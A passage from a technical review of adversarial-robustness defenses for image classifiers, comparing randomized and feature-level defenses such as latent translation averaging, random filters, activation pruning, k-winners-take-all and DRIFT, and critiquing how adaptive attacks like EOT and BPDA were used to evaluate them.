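| ResNet-18, MART | 52.90% → 58.13% | 48.95% → 54.61% | 44.27% → 50.72% |

The 7.2-point AutoAttack gain on the TRADES network looks too large, since the Ensemble gain is only 2.9 points. The plain TRADES network scores 6.6 points lower on AutoAttack than on the Ensemble measure, a drop more than three times that of the plain ResNet-18 in the main comparison. Its AutoAttack score may come from a different network. Until someone reruns that test, the Ensemble gain is the safer figure.

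### The cost of running the defense

Latent translation averaging runs the early part of the network once for each shifted copy. Lao and colleagues measured the cost on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-sized pictures:

| Largest shift d | Copies | Total time | Network time only | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defense) | 1 | 0.095 s | 0.007 s | 158 MB |
| 1 | 9 | 0.114 s | 0.010 s | 225 MB |
| 2 | 25 | 0.133 s | 0.019 s | 384 MB |
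| 3 | 49 | 0.158 s | 0.028 s | 650 MB |

Processing 49 copies takes only four times as long as processing one, because a graphics card can process many in parallel. Much of the remaining time goes to shifting the pictures in slow Python loops, which better code could avoid.

These timings apply to a system that handles one picture at a time. A busy server may already fill its graphics card with different pictures, so the extra copies would have to share it. The affected layers could then take nearly 49 times as long to run. Stopping at d = 1 needs only nine copies, and in the ResNet-50 tests at 8/255 it gave 9.9 of the 12.7 points gained with d = 3, although that attack was fairly weak.

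Lao and colleagues point out that their method needs no training, while adversarial training takes over six times as long as ordinary training. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, however, they apply averaging to an adversarially trained network, so those results require both averaging and adversarial training.

FSR has the opposite pattern of costs, with extra training but only one pass per picture afterwards.

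### Does a costlier attack count as robustness?

Averaging also makes attacks slower and increases their memory use. PGD-100 took about eight times as long to create adversarial images when the attacker used every shift. For a single 224×224 image on the ResNet-50, the attack's memory use rose from 346 MB to 10.6 GB. Lao and colleagues call this an exponential increase that makes such attacks impractical on standard hardware, and they consider it an advantage of the defense.

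Memory use grew about 31-fold for 49 copies, so the increase was less than proportional, not exponential. Many graphics cards have more than 10.6 GB of memory.

An attacker can avoid most of the increase anyway. The memory fills up because the program stores the intermediate results of all the copies at once, but the gradient is a sum with one term per copy:

∇ₓL = (1/N) · Σ J_gᵀ v

Here v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the averaged features, and J_g describes how the aligned features of copy g change with the picture. The attacker can compute the gradient in three steps:

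1. Run the copies one at a time, keep only a running average of their features, and compute v from it.
2. Run each copy again, this time storing its intermediate results, and compute its term J_gᵀ v.
3. Add the term to a running total and clear the memory before moving to the next copy.

This gives exactly the same gradient and uses little more memory than an attack on one copy, but it requires one extra forward pass per copy. An attacker could save time by using only a few randomly chosen shifts at each step, though the gradient would be noisier.

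Robust accuracy measures whether an attacker can find an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, and making each one take eight times as long to compute doesn't change which examples exist. Researchers also routinely give attackers much more than eight times the computation. Xie and colleagues, for example, extended their attack from 10 steps to 2,000. The extra time can still matter in practice, since someone who needs millions of adversarial images, or has to produce them in real time, may give up.

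The defender must also process the extra copies for every picture, including the vast majority that nobody has attacked, while the attacker does the extra computation only for the pictures they choose. A fixed factor of eight becomes less of an obstacle as computing gets cheaper.

When a defense takes a lot of compute to attack, the evidence for its robustness is also weaker, because researchers run fewer and shorter attacks. With 49 copies, the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack's Square Attack can use per image become 245,000 passes through the defended layers, which may be why the AutoAttack result is missing. It makes sense to report the compute an attack needs alongside robust accuracy, but not as a substitute for it.

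### A comparison with feature noise

Lao and colleagues also compared their method with a defense by Ukita and Ohki (2023) that introduces randomness into the features. They used Ukita and Ohki's attack, which targets the features and can visibly change the picture. In a second test, they limited how much the attack could change the picture.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Original attack | Limited attack |
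|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1.72% | 2.14% |
| Feature noise | 8.13% | 11.09% |
| Feature noise and latent translation averaging | 8.56% | not reported |
| Latent translation averaging alone | not reported | 12.36% |

They conclude that averaging complements the feature-noise defense and does better on its own against the limited attack. The differences are only 0.4 and 1.3 points, and random guessing would give 10% accuracy on this dataset. Neither defense is useful at these accuracies, so the test is weak evidence about which approach is better.

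### Random and fixed changes to the input

Latent translation averaging normally uses a fixed set of shifts, so its results can't show whether randomness helps. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) tested this more directly in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* by comparing fixed changes to the input, such as compression or fewer color levels, with several kinds of random noise.

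When the attacker ignored the defense, the two kinds of defense worked equally well. PGD and C&W reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to 0%, and the best setting of each defense raised it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The best settings also changed the image by about the same total amount. The size of the change affected accuracy much more than whether it was random or what pattern it followed.

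As in some of the tests of random resizing and padding, the attacks looked for the smallest change that fools the network, and a slight disturbance can easily undo such a change. Dziedzic and Krishnan also measured how sharply the network's confidence curves around a picture. The curvature was on average about ten times higher around adversarial pictures, which makes their wrong labels less stable than the correct labels of ordinary pictures. An attacker can avoid this weakness by moving the picture farther past the network's decision boundary.

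The next experiment tested an attacker who knows that the defense changes the input but may be wrong about how. The attacker assumed a particular defense and took a single adaptive step against it. The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 when the attacker assumed the correct defense and when the attacker assumed Laplace noise, which is random noise with occasional large values. SVD compression simplifies an image by keeping only its strongest patterns.

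| Actual defense | Clean | Correct defense assumed | Laplace noise assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency compression (fixed) | 93.32% | 0.20% | 3.05% |
| Fewer color levels (fixed) | 93.01% | 0.70% | 23.35% |
| SVD compression (fixed) | 93.12% | 0.77% | 24.60% |
| Gaussian noise (random) | 92.53% | 51.50% | 23.80% |
| Uniform noise (random) | 91.60% | 48.05% | 39.15% |
| Laplace noise (random) | 91.35% | 46.70% | 46.70% |

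Against an attacker who assumed the correct defense but was limited to one adaptive step, the fixed defenses fell below 1% accuracy, while the random ones kept about half their accuracy. With no limit on the number of steps, accuracy with the random defenses fell to 0%, so the random noise had made the attack take more computation without making the network robust.

The attacker didn't need to know the exact defense either. Attacks on a Gaussian noise defense worked much better when they assumed Laplace noise than when they assumed Gaussian noise. Preparing for stronger noise probably pushed the images so far past the decision boundary that the weaker noise couldn't bring them back. Hiding the type of transformation is therefore poor protection if the attacker can prepare for a stronger one.

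These defenses used normally trained networks, whereas the CIFAR-10 comparison of latent translation averaging used an adversarially trained one. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that changing the input gave almost no protection against adaptive attacks unless the network had seen the same changes during training. This fits the results of Pérez and colleagues, who found that crops helped only in networks trained with random crops.

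### Moving the noise inside the network

The location of the noise mattered more than its type. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested RobustNet, an existing design that adds random noise in front of every convolutional layer. On a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, noise in front of all the layers made the network more robust than noise on the input alone or in the inner layers alone, even when they increased the input noise.

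The network needs to train with such noise. The clearest example is a variant that adds noise to the weights instead of the features. When a small amount of noise was added only at test time, that network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. Training with the noise restored its accuracy on clean images. Latent translation averaging avoids this problem because networks can usually handle slightly shifted images without extra training.

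Dziedzic and Krishnan also attacked RobustNet using expectation over transformation (EOT) with ten random draws. This lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws had a diminishing effect. They concluded that part of RobustNet's apparent robustness came from unreliable gradients. Even under the EOT attack, a network with both noise and adversarial training was more robust than one with adversarial training alone. Randomness inside the network can therefore make an adversarially trained network more robust, though by less than a test without EOT would suggest.

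They were more doubtful about averaging RobustNet's predictions over several random draws. Suppose the network chooses between two classes and each draw has a 60% chance of being correct. A majority vote over 11 independent draws is then correct about 75% of the time. If each draw has only a 40% chance, the vote is correct about 25% of the time. Averaging helps only on pictures where most draws are right, so it can lower accuracy under a stronger attack.

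The same reasoning may explain why averaging works well on adversarially trained networks. For many attacked pictures, these networks still classify most of the copies correctly, and averaging corrects the few that are wrong.

### Random filters in the first layer

In *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters*, Dong and Xu (2023) replaced 48 of the 64 learned filters in the first layer of a ResNet-18 with random ones. The network draws their weights from a normal distribution and redraws them between the attack and the final prediction.

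This works because random filters can keep most of the information in a picture. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that a random linear map F with enough outputs approximately preserves distances:

(1 − e) · ‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖² ≤ (1 + e) · ‖x − y‖²

A 3×3 patch of a color picture has 27 values. 48 random filters produce 48 different weighted sums of those values, which is normally enough to reconstruct the patch exactly. The later layers can therefore learn to recognize pictures even though the filters keep changing.

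The filters preserve the adversarial perturbation just as well, so they don't remove noise as a denoising block is meant to. They change the form in which the perturbation reaches the later layers. A perturbation fitted to one set of filters may then fail with the next set, much as a perturbation fitted to one position failed after one-pixel padding.

Dong and Xu compared random filters with random noise in the features. All four networks had adversarial training, and the budget was 8/255:

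| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 81.84% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| Added noise | 81.24% | 57.61% | 62.25% |
| Multiplied noise | 83.16% | 59.49% | 63.78% |
| Random filters | 83.79% | 61.27% | 64.38% |

The gain of 16.7 points under AutoAttack is seven times FSR's gain in the comparison by Lao and colleagues. But all three random networks score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, which is normally the weaker attack. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, random filters scored 63.71% under PGD-20 and 68.71% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack probably stopped as soon as a picture fooled the network with one set of filters, and the next set often gave the correct answer.

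Simple added noise provides 14.6 of the 16.7 points gained under AutoAttack, so most of the gain comes from having any randomness at all against an attacker who doesn't average over it. Dong and Xu don't test EOT attacks, so their results don't measure how much of the gain would remain against an attacker who averages over many sets of filters.

They also note that accuracy hardly falls when PGD takes more steps, and present this as a strength. The result could equally mean that the extra steps only fit the perturbation more closely to filters that the network is about to replace.

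The best location differs from the one that Dziedzic and Krishnan found. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 64.38% with random filters in the first layer, 63.57% in the second, 53.39% in the sixth and 48.06% in the fourteenth, where the gain had almost disappeared. Using them throughout the first block lowered clean accuracy to 73.76%. Replacing most of a layer's filters disturbs the network much more than adding a little noise, which may be why random filters work best in only one layer. Early random filters also change the input to every later layer, so they disrupt a fitted perturbation the most, but this benefit is the easiest for EOT to remove.

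A simple control would separate the effect of randomness from that of the other changes to the network by drawing the random filters once and keeping them fixed during training and testing. If this fixed network were as robust as the random version is against an attacker who uses EOT, the robustness would come from the filters rather than their randomness. The ablations by Dong and Xu vary the location and share of the random filters and the penalty on the size of the learned weights, but they always draw new filters.

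## Tests with attacks that take the defense into account

Dong and Xu didn't test their random filters against an attacker who averages over many draws. Outside researchers have run such tests on several other defenses, working out why the original attack had failed and then directing a better one at the whole defended model. The table shows accuracy under both attacks.

| Defense | Acts on | Earlier attack | Re-test |
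|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel dropping, image quilting and similar | input | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | input | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Guided denoiser | input | 69.2% | 0% |
| BaRT, rebuilt by the re-testers | input | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| Tuned random transformations | input | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | features | 76.7% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all | features | 13.1% | 0% |
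| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | features | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Datasets, networks and budgets differ between rows, and in some rows they also differ between the two tests. But these differences can't explain drops this large, which occur with both kinds of defense.

Adversarial training resisted these attacks much better. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients, of which they broke six completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and no attack lowered their accuracy below the claimed level. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

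### Transformations that hide the draw

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) proposed five changes to the input. Three were familiar: cropping and rescaling, fewer color levels, and JPEG compression. The fourth drops random pixels and fills them in with a smoothing method called total variance minimization. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean pictures. The best of the five kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues could not break the defenses with white-box attacks, which they attributed to randomness that the attacker can't see.

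Athalye and colleagues reproduced the high accuracy, then attacked each defense. They used expectation over transformation (EOT) for random cropping. JPEG compression and reduced color levels have no useful gradient, so they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replacing each transformation with the identity function in the backward pass. Pixel dropping and quilting required both methods. Accuracy with the strongest of the five defenses fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, and the model assigned every attacked image the wrong class that the attacker had chosen.

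Random resizing and padding failed for a similar reason. According to Athalye and colleagues, the original attack had overfitted to its 21 fixed patterns. Drawing new patterns at every step reduced Inception v3's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws. A single perturbation therefore worked for nearly any pattern, and hiding the pattern gave no protection.

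The guided denoiser is a smooth network with no randomness, so Athalye and Carlini could attack it by running unmodified PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, smaller than in the original tests, accuracy was 0% and every targeted attack succeeded.

The original tests used only oblivious attackers, a term Carlini helped introduce. He and Athalye explain that the term was meant to describe an extremely weak attacker, to show that some defenses fail even against such an attacker. They consider security against one useless in practice, since any serious attacker would allow for the possibility of a defense. The same note tests pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the picture. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0% as well.

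### Poor stand-ins for BaRT's transformations

The weak point of the original attack on the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) was its use of small networks to imitate the transformations. Raff and colleagues couldn't release their code or weights, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense with their help. They trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD with EOT at 16/255. Only the way of computing gradients changed:

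| Gradients through the transformations | 26 transformations | 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Most of BaRT's transformations are differentiable, so an attacker does not need networks to imitate them. The networks used for this did worse than the identity function.

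Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each imitation network has five layers with 5×5 kernels and one with a 3×3 kernel, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels up to 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 positions away. Cropping a picture 224 pixels wide can move its contents much farther than that. The networks were also trained on unmodified pictures, but during an attack they receive pictures that earlier transformations have changed. Finally, the attack multiplies the gradients of all the steps in the chain, so one bad imitation can spoil the result.

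They recommend that random defenses use only differentiable transformations, so that others can test them properly. Test-time transformation ensembling already does this, since its flips and crops are differentiable.

### When averaging over draws isn't enough

BaRT's weakness might have come from badly chosen settings. To give the approach its best chance, Sitawarin and colleagues assembled 33 types of transformation, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and tuned how often and how strongly each one applied. They did this with Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try. Then they compared three attacks:

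| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Standard EOT attack | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Their new attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On Imagenette, the standard EOT attack made a defense with almost no robustness look very strong. A new attack uses a different loss and a better optimizer, and Sitawarin and colleagues explain its success in terms of the variance of the gradients.

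Variance matters because PGD uses only the sign of the estimated gradient, which noise can flip. Suppose that the loss rises with a pixel's brightness at an average slope of 0.01, but the slope for a single random draw typically differs from this by 0.1. The average over ten draws is then off by about 0.1/√10 ≈ 0.03, three times the slope, and has the wrong sign more than a third of the time, so PGD moves many pixels the wrong way. With 400 draws, the error shrinks to 0.005 and the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. An attacker can average more draws or find a loss and an optimizer that tolerate the noise.

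AutoAttack is normally the harder test, but in the table it left accuracy 27 points higher than the standard EOT attack on CIFAR-10 and 15 points higher on Imagenette, even though it also used EOT. The AutoAttack results for Dong and Xu's random filters, which didn't use EOT, could therefore be large overestimates.

Sitawarin and colleagues also used their new attack for adversarial training. This didn't work on Imagenette because the attack couldn't produce strong enough examples to train on. It worked better on CIFAR-10, but the random defense still did worse than ordinary adversarial training without random transformations.

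### Pruning activations at random

Randomness inside the network can fail in the same way. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treat attack and defense as a game in which the best strategy is generally a random one. Their method works on an already trained network. In each layer it gives activation hⱼ a probability in proportion to its size:

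pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

It then draws r times from this distribution, keeps every activation that is drawn at least once, and sets the others to zero. It divides each kept activation by its probability of being kept, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r, so that its average over many repetitions equals the original activation.

For example, suppose the activations are 6, 3 and 1, and the defense makes three draws. It keeps them with probabilities of 94%, 66% and 27%, and scales the ones it keeps to 6.4, 4.6 and 3.7. It almost always leaves large activations nearly unchanged, but it usually removes small ones and occasionally makes them much larger.

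Dhillon and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. With an iterative attack and a budget of four brightness levels, they found:

| Network | Attack computed on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | the undefended network | 31.0% |
| With pruning | the network with pruning | 76.7% |
| With pruning | the undefended network | 50.8% |

The attacker who ignored the pruning did far more damage than the one who targeted it. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, and it means the true robust accuracy was at most 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to attacks on the pruned network being noisier and needing more computation, and still concluded that pruning makes networks robust.

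In the original tests, the attack in the table was iterative, but it took only four steps because it moved one brightness level per step and stopped when it had used up the budget. Athalye and colleagues write that these tests used only a single gradient step, which isn't quite right. In their own work, they used between 100 and 10,000 steps.

They also found that the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode. This probably happened in the rescaling, because the smallest activations have a tiny chance of surviving. After fixing this and averaging over ten draws per step, they reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of just under four brightness levels and to 0% at about eight. The iterative attack of Dhillon and colleagues had also averaged over ten draws, so the longer attack and the repaired gradients probably explain the lower accuracy, though the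 two groups also used different networks.

Long computing times had limited the first test. According to Dhillon and colleagues, one backward pass for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics cards, and averaging over 1,000 draws took about six hours. Athalye and colleagues don't count such computing times as robustness.

### Keeping only the largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy gradients on purpose. Their network replaces the usual ReLU with a rule that looks at a whole layer at once:

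φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values in the layer, and 0 otherwise

In the most robust version, k is 10% of the layer's size. The rule contains no randomness, but a small change in the activations can make the output jump. Suppose a layer has activations of 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00, k is 2, and the next layer weights them by +1, +1 and −1. The rule keeps the two largest, the first and second, and the result is 8.01. If an attacker lowers the second activation by 0.01 and raises the third by 0.01, the rule keeps the first and third, and the result drops to 1.99. With ReLU, the same change would move the result only from 5.01 to 4.99.

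Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide layer even a very small change to the picture is likely to alter which activations survive. A gradient computed at one point is therefore useless a tiny distance away. Training still works because a change to the weights alters the surviving set for only a few training pictures at a time, and the resulting jumps in their loss hardly affect the total.

On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255, a normally trained ResNet-18 with this rule kept 13.1% accuracy under the strongest of their attacks, and the same network with ReLU kept 0.0%. With adversarial training, accuracy was 50.7% with the rule and 43.6% with ReLU. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth approximation for an attacker to use in BPDA, and they expected the errors of any approximation to build up from layer to layer. They also looked for one of the warning signs and did not find it, since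 adversarial examples from a separately trained copy did less damage than white-box attacks.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains why that check was falsely reassuring. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if their training starts from different weights, so attacks often transfer poorly between them. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they cannot disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. The white-box attacks were also flawed, because they took only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and some minimized a different distance measure from the one that defined the budget.

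The re-test began with 400 steps of ordinary PGD. The loss jumped up and down instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the loss close to a clean image. It stayed flat, jumped to a new level, and stayed flat again within a 0.1% change to the input, so each gradient described the loss only on the small flat stretch where it was computed.

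They therefore averaged over many plateaus. Apart from a constant factor, their estimate was

g(x) = (1/M) · Σ ∇L(f(x + δⱼ), y)

with M = 20,000 random perturbations δⱼ whose standard deviation was the full budget of 8/255. The calculation resembles EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

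This reverses the original ranking. The adversarially trained network with ReLU had scored about seven points lower, but it is partly robust, while the one with k-winners-take-all isn't. Adversarial training learns only from the adversarial examples that its own attack finds, and a defense that blocks PGD also blocks it during training. Athalye and colleagues had seen the same effect with thermometer encoding, an input defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Their attack reduced its claimed accuracy with adversarial training from 80% to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone.

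Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defenses. Nearly all of the papers that proposed them had already included some kind of adaptive attack, often one that had worked against an older defense. The new attacks used only known techniques and lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defenses, but no single attack would have worked on all of them. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

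### What an adaptive attack on CAS, CIFS and FSR would target

Those thirteen defenses predate Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS) and Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR). The closest thing to such a test of CAS is Yan and colleagues' attack on its first module. The groups that designed CIFS and FSR ran the comparable tests of those defenses.

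Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to find the one or two parts that a defense depends on and target those. In FSR, that would be the Separation Net. Another of their techniques uses the features at an inner layer instead of the class scores. The attacker picks a clean image from a different class and changes the attacked image until the two images' features match at that layer. Using this attack just after the FSR module would show whether the module blocks misleading features. AutoAttack uses only the final scores, so it tests this less directly.

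### Filters trained to disagree

EOT succeeds because the gradients for different random draws have something in common. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) try to remove that common part. Their defense puts four small learned filters in front of an unchanged classifier and picks one at random for each pass. Each filter consists of two 3×3 convolutions with a ReLU between them and adds its output to the image.

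They call the common part gradient consensus. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss when the picture passes through filter i, the consensus between two filters at a picture x is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

Γ(fᵢ, fⱼ; x) = ( gᵢ · gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖) )²

For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, so their consensus is 0.92. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their consensus is 0. Because the cosine is squared, (3, 4) and (−3, −4) have a consensus of 1, the maximum, even though any small step that helps an attacker against one filter hurts them against the other. Training to reduce Γ therefore pushes gradients toward right angles and away from direct opposition, even though direct opposition would be harder on the attacker.

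The training loss has four parts:

- the classification error on clean pictures, averaged over the filters
- a Jacobian separation loss, which penalizes filters for responding alike to small changes in the picture
- a score separation loss, which penalizes similar gradients of the class scores
- an adversarial loss, which is the error of the worst filter on pictures attacked with PGD

Both separation losses use squared cosines along random directions, because comparing the full derivatives would take too much computation. The attack in the adversarial loss targets the classifier without any filter.

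Guesmi and Shafique compared defenses on ImageNet, using attacks with 40 steps and perturbations of up to 4/255. The table shows their results for a ResNet-v2. The attacks on JPEG compression and BaRT combined EOT with BPDA, and those in the other rows used EOT without BPDA.

| Defense | Clean | Adaptive PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 44.97% | 0% | 0% |
| BaRT | 50.79% | 6.0% | 0% |
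| Adversarial training | 64.37% | 16.32% | 3.12% |
| First-layer filter with adversarial training | 61.67% | 25.12% | 24.63% |
| DiffPure | 67.79% | 36.43% | 40.93% |
| DRIFT | 84.66% | 53.78% | 50.12% |

The first-layer filter is by Suresh and colleagues. DiffPure adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. DiffPure takes 5 to 17 seconds per picture, while DRIFT takes less than a thousandth of a second.

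On these figures, a randomized transformation has more than twice the robust accuracy of a filter built into the network. Guesmi and Shafique also retrained the filters without some of the losses:

| Separation losses | PGD on the classifier alone | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.66% | 3.70% |
| Jacobian only | 77.21% | 39.80% |
| Scores only | 76.43% | 47.61% |
| Both | 76.19% | 53.78% |

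The four versions differ by less than two points when the attacker ignores the filters, but by 50 points under the adaptive attack. Filters trained without the separation losses learn only to undo attacks on an undefended classifier, as the guided denoiser does, and they fail in much the same way. The separation losses make the adaptive attack less successful, either because fewer adversarial examples exist or because the attack is worse at finding them.

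### How strong was the attack on DRIFT?

Adding BPDA to the attack made it weaker, which is a sign of a problem with the evaluation. DRIFT kept 53.78% accuracy on the ResNet-v2 under PGD with EOT and 60.19% when the attack also used BPDA, and the same happened on all four networks. Guesmi and Shafique highlight the higher figure in their text, but the lower one is the relevant one because the filters are differentiable and the attack doesn't need BPDA. BPDA replaces each filter's true gradient with that of the identity function, which leaves the attacker with only the classifier's gradient, and the adversarial loss trained the filters against attacks that use just that gradient.

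That figure comes from an attack with only five random draws per step. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, Guesmi and Shafique also tried more draws:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 4/255, increasing the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowers accuracy by 19 points, and accuracy is still falling. A similar drop on the ResNet-v2 would leave about 35% accuracy, which is still above the first-layer filter's but no longer above DiffPure's.

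Sampling is also a poor way to attack a defense with only four filters. If all four are equally likely, five draws include every filter only 23% of the time, ten draws 78% and twenty draws 99%. An attacker could instead compute the gradient for each filter once and average the four. This gives the exact expected gradient and takes one fewer pass per step than the attack in the main comparison. It should do at least as much damage as sampling 20 draws.

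Perpendicular gradients wouldn't prevent an attack on all four filters at once. Suppose the four gradients are perpendicular and each has length 1. A small step along their average raises the loss for every filter by 1/√4, or half as much as a step of the same length aimed at that filter alone. The attacker therefore needs more steps or a larger perturbation budget, but can still make progress. The paper's theory doesn't cover this case, because its main theorem concerns only perturbations made for one filter and then tried on the others.

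The paper's transfer results suggest that even an attack on one filter might beat the five-draw attack. On the ResNet-v2, PGD against the first filter left the other three with accuracies of 60.32%, 58.73% and 61.38%. Guesmi and Shafique don't report the first filter's accuracy under this attack, but small smooth filters in front of a normally trained classifier are usually easy to attack, as the guided denoiser was. If the first filter's accuracy fell to zero, the average over the four filters would be 45.1%, well below the 53.78% under the five-draw attack. The attack on one filter would be stronger as long as it brought that filter's accuracy below about 35%.

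Guesmi and Shafique checked for gradient masking on ViT-B/16 by comparing the slope predicted by the gradient with the measured change in the loss along random directions of length 1. The typical mismatch was 0.005 to 0.008, which they consider small. However, the gradient's typical length was 1.67, and a 224×224 color image has 150,528 values, so the slope along a random direction should be only about 1.67/√150,528 ≈ 0.004. The mismatch is therefore at least as large as the slope itself. They used the identity function in place of the filters' gradients for this check as well, which may explain the poor match.

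The comparison itself also has problems. All 18 accuracies for JPEG compression on the ResNet-v2, with and without an attack, are multiples of 1/189, which suggests that those tests used only 189 pictures. The margin of error would then be about seven points either way. With the stronger compression setting, accuracy was higher under one of the attacks (62.43%) than on clean pictures (44.97%), although an attack shouldn't make a classifier more accurate.

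The adversarially trained baselines look weak too. The first-layer filter was combined with training that used a single PGD step. Plain adversarial training scored only 16.32% under PGD, whereas the ResNet-152 that Qin and colleagues trained for the same budget kept 39.7% under an untargeted attack. DRIFT kept about as much on ViT-B/16 with 20 draws, so its lead over good adversarial training is uncertain. DRIFT's advantage on clean images is more certain because it doesn't depend on the attack, and the classifier needs no retraining.

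## Tests against attackers who cannot see the model

The attacks that broke the guided denoiser, BaRT and stochastic activation pruning all used gradients of the defended model. A company that offers its model only through a web service doesn't reveal those gradients, so an attacker must rely on images crafted against other networks or on repeated queries. Two public contests tested defenses against transferred images, and separate research has studied attacks that use queries.

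### The 2017 contest

Google Brain organized the first contest for the 2017 NIPS conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, teams submitted 156 attacks and 107 defenses as programs. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images similar to those in ImageNet, then ran every defense on the results. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels, with the limit drawn at random for each batch of 100 images. They couldn't query the defenses. A defense earned a point for each image it classified correctly, so its final score was its average accuracy over the attacks. After the contest, the organizers also calculated each defense's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most.

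| Place | Defense | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guided denoisers | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | Median filter on the picture | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Entry with the best worst case | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Adversarially trained network alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The top two defenses would swap places if they were ranked by their results against the worst attack. The averages are high partly because many attacks were weak. The organizers describe the 65 targeted attacks as much weaker than the rest, and the baseline untargeted attack fooled the defenses only 35% of the time.

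Some attackers also knew more than the rules suggest. The adversarially trained network in the last row was publicly available, and the two best untargeted attacks computed gradients on it. The runner-up put its random transformations in front of the same network and averaged the predictions, which raised accuracy against the worst attack from 1.9% to 25.2%. This gain was measured against attackers who had prepared for the network but not for the transformations.

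The contest doesn't compare feature-level defenses with transformations, because the top two entries both altered the input image. They also used different networks. Liao and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each of four networks, using 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the networks' outputs.

### The all-or-nothing rule

The 2018 contest used a stricter rule, under which a picture counts as correct only if the defense correctly classifies every attacker's version of it. Suppose five attackers each fool a defense on 10% of the pictures, so its average accuracy is 90%. Under the 2018 rule, it scores 90% if all five fool it on the same pictures, but only 50% if each fools it on different ones. The score can't exceed the accuracy against the attack that fools the defense most often, so the 2017 winner would have scored at most 11.8% under this rule in its own contest.

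Xie and colleagues applied the rule to the 2017 winner, using the five best attacks from that contest and a budget of 32 brightness levels. It scored 0.04%. Two of the attacks did most of the damage, and without them it scored 13.4%. The doubled budget probably explains part of the collapse, since Liao and colleagues had trained their denoisers for 16 levels. But Xie and colleagues had trained their own networks for 16 levels as well, and those held up far better:

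| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | All-or-nothing accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added blocks | 43.1% |
| Four blocks without a filter | 44.1% |
| Four blocks with local filters | 43.6–44.4% |
| Four blocks with dot-product non-local filters | 46.2% |
| Four blocks with Gaussian non-local filters | 46.4% |
| Gaussian non-local blocks after every residual block | 49.5% |

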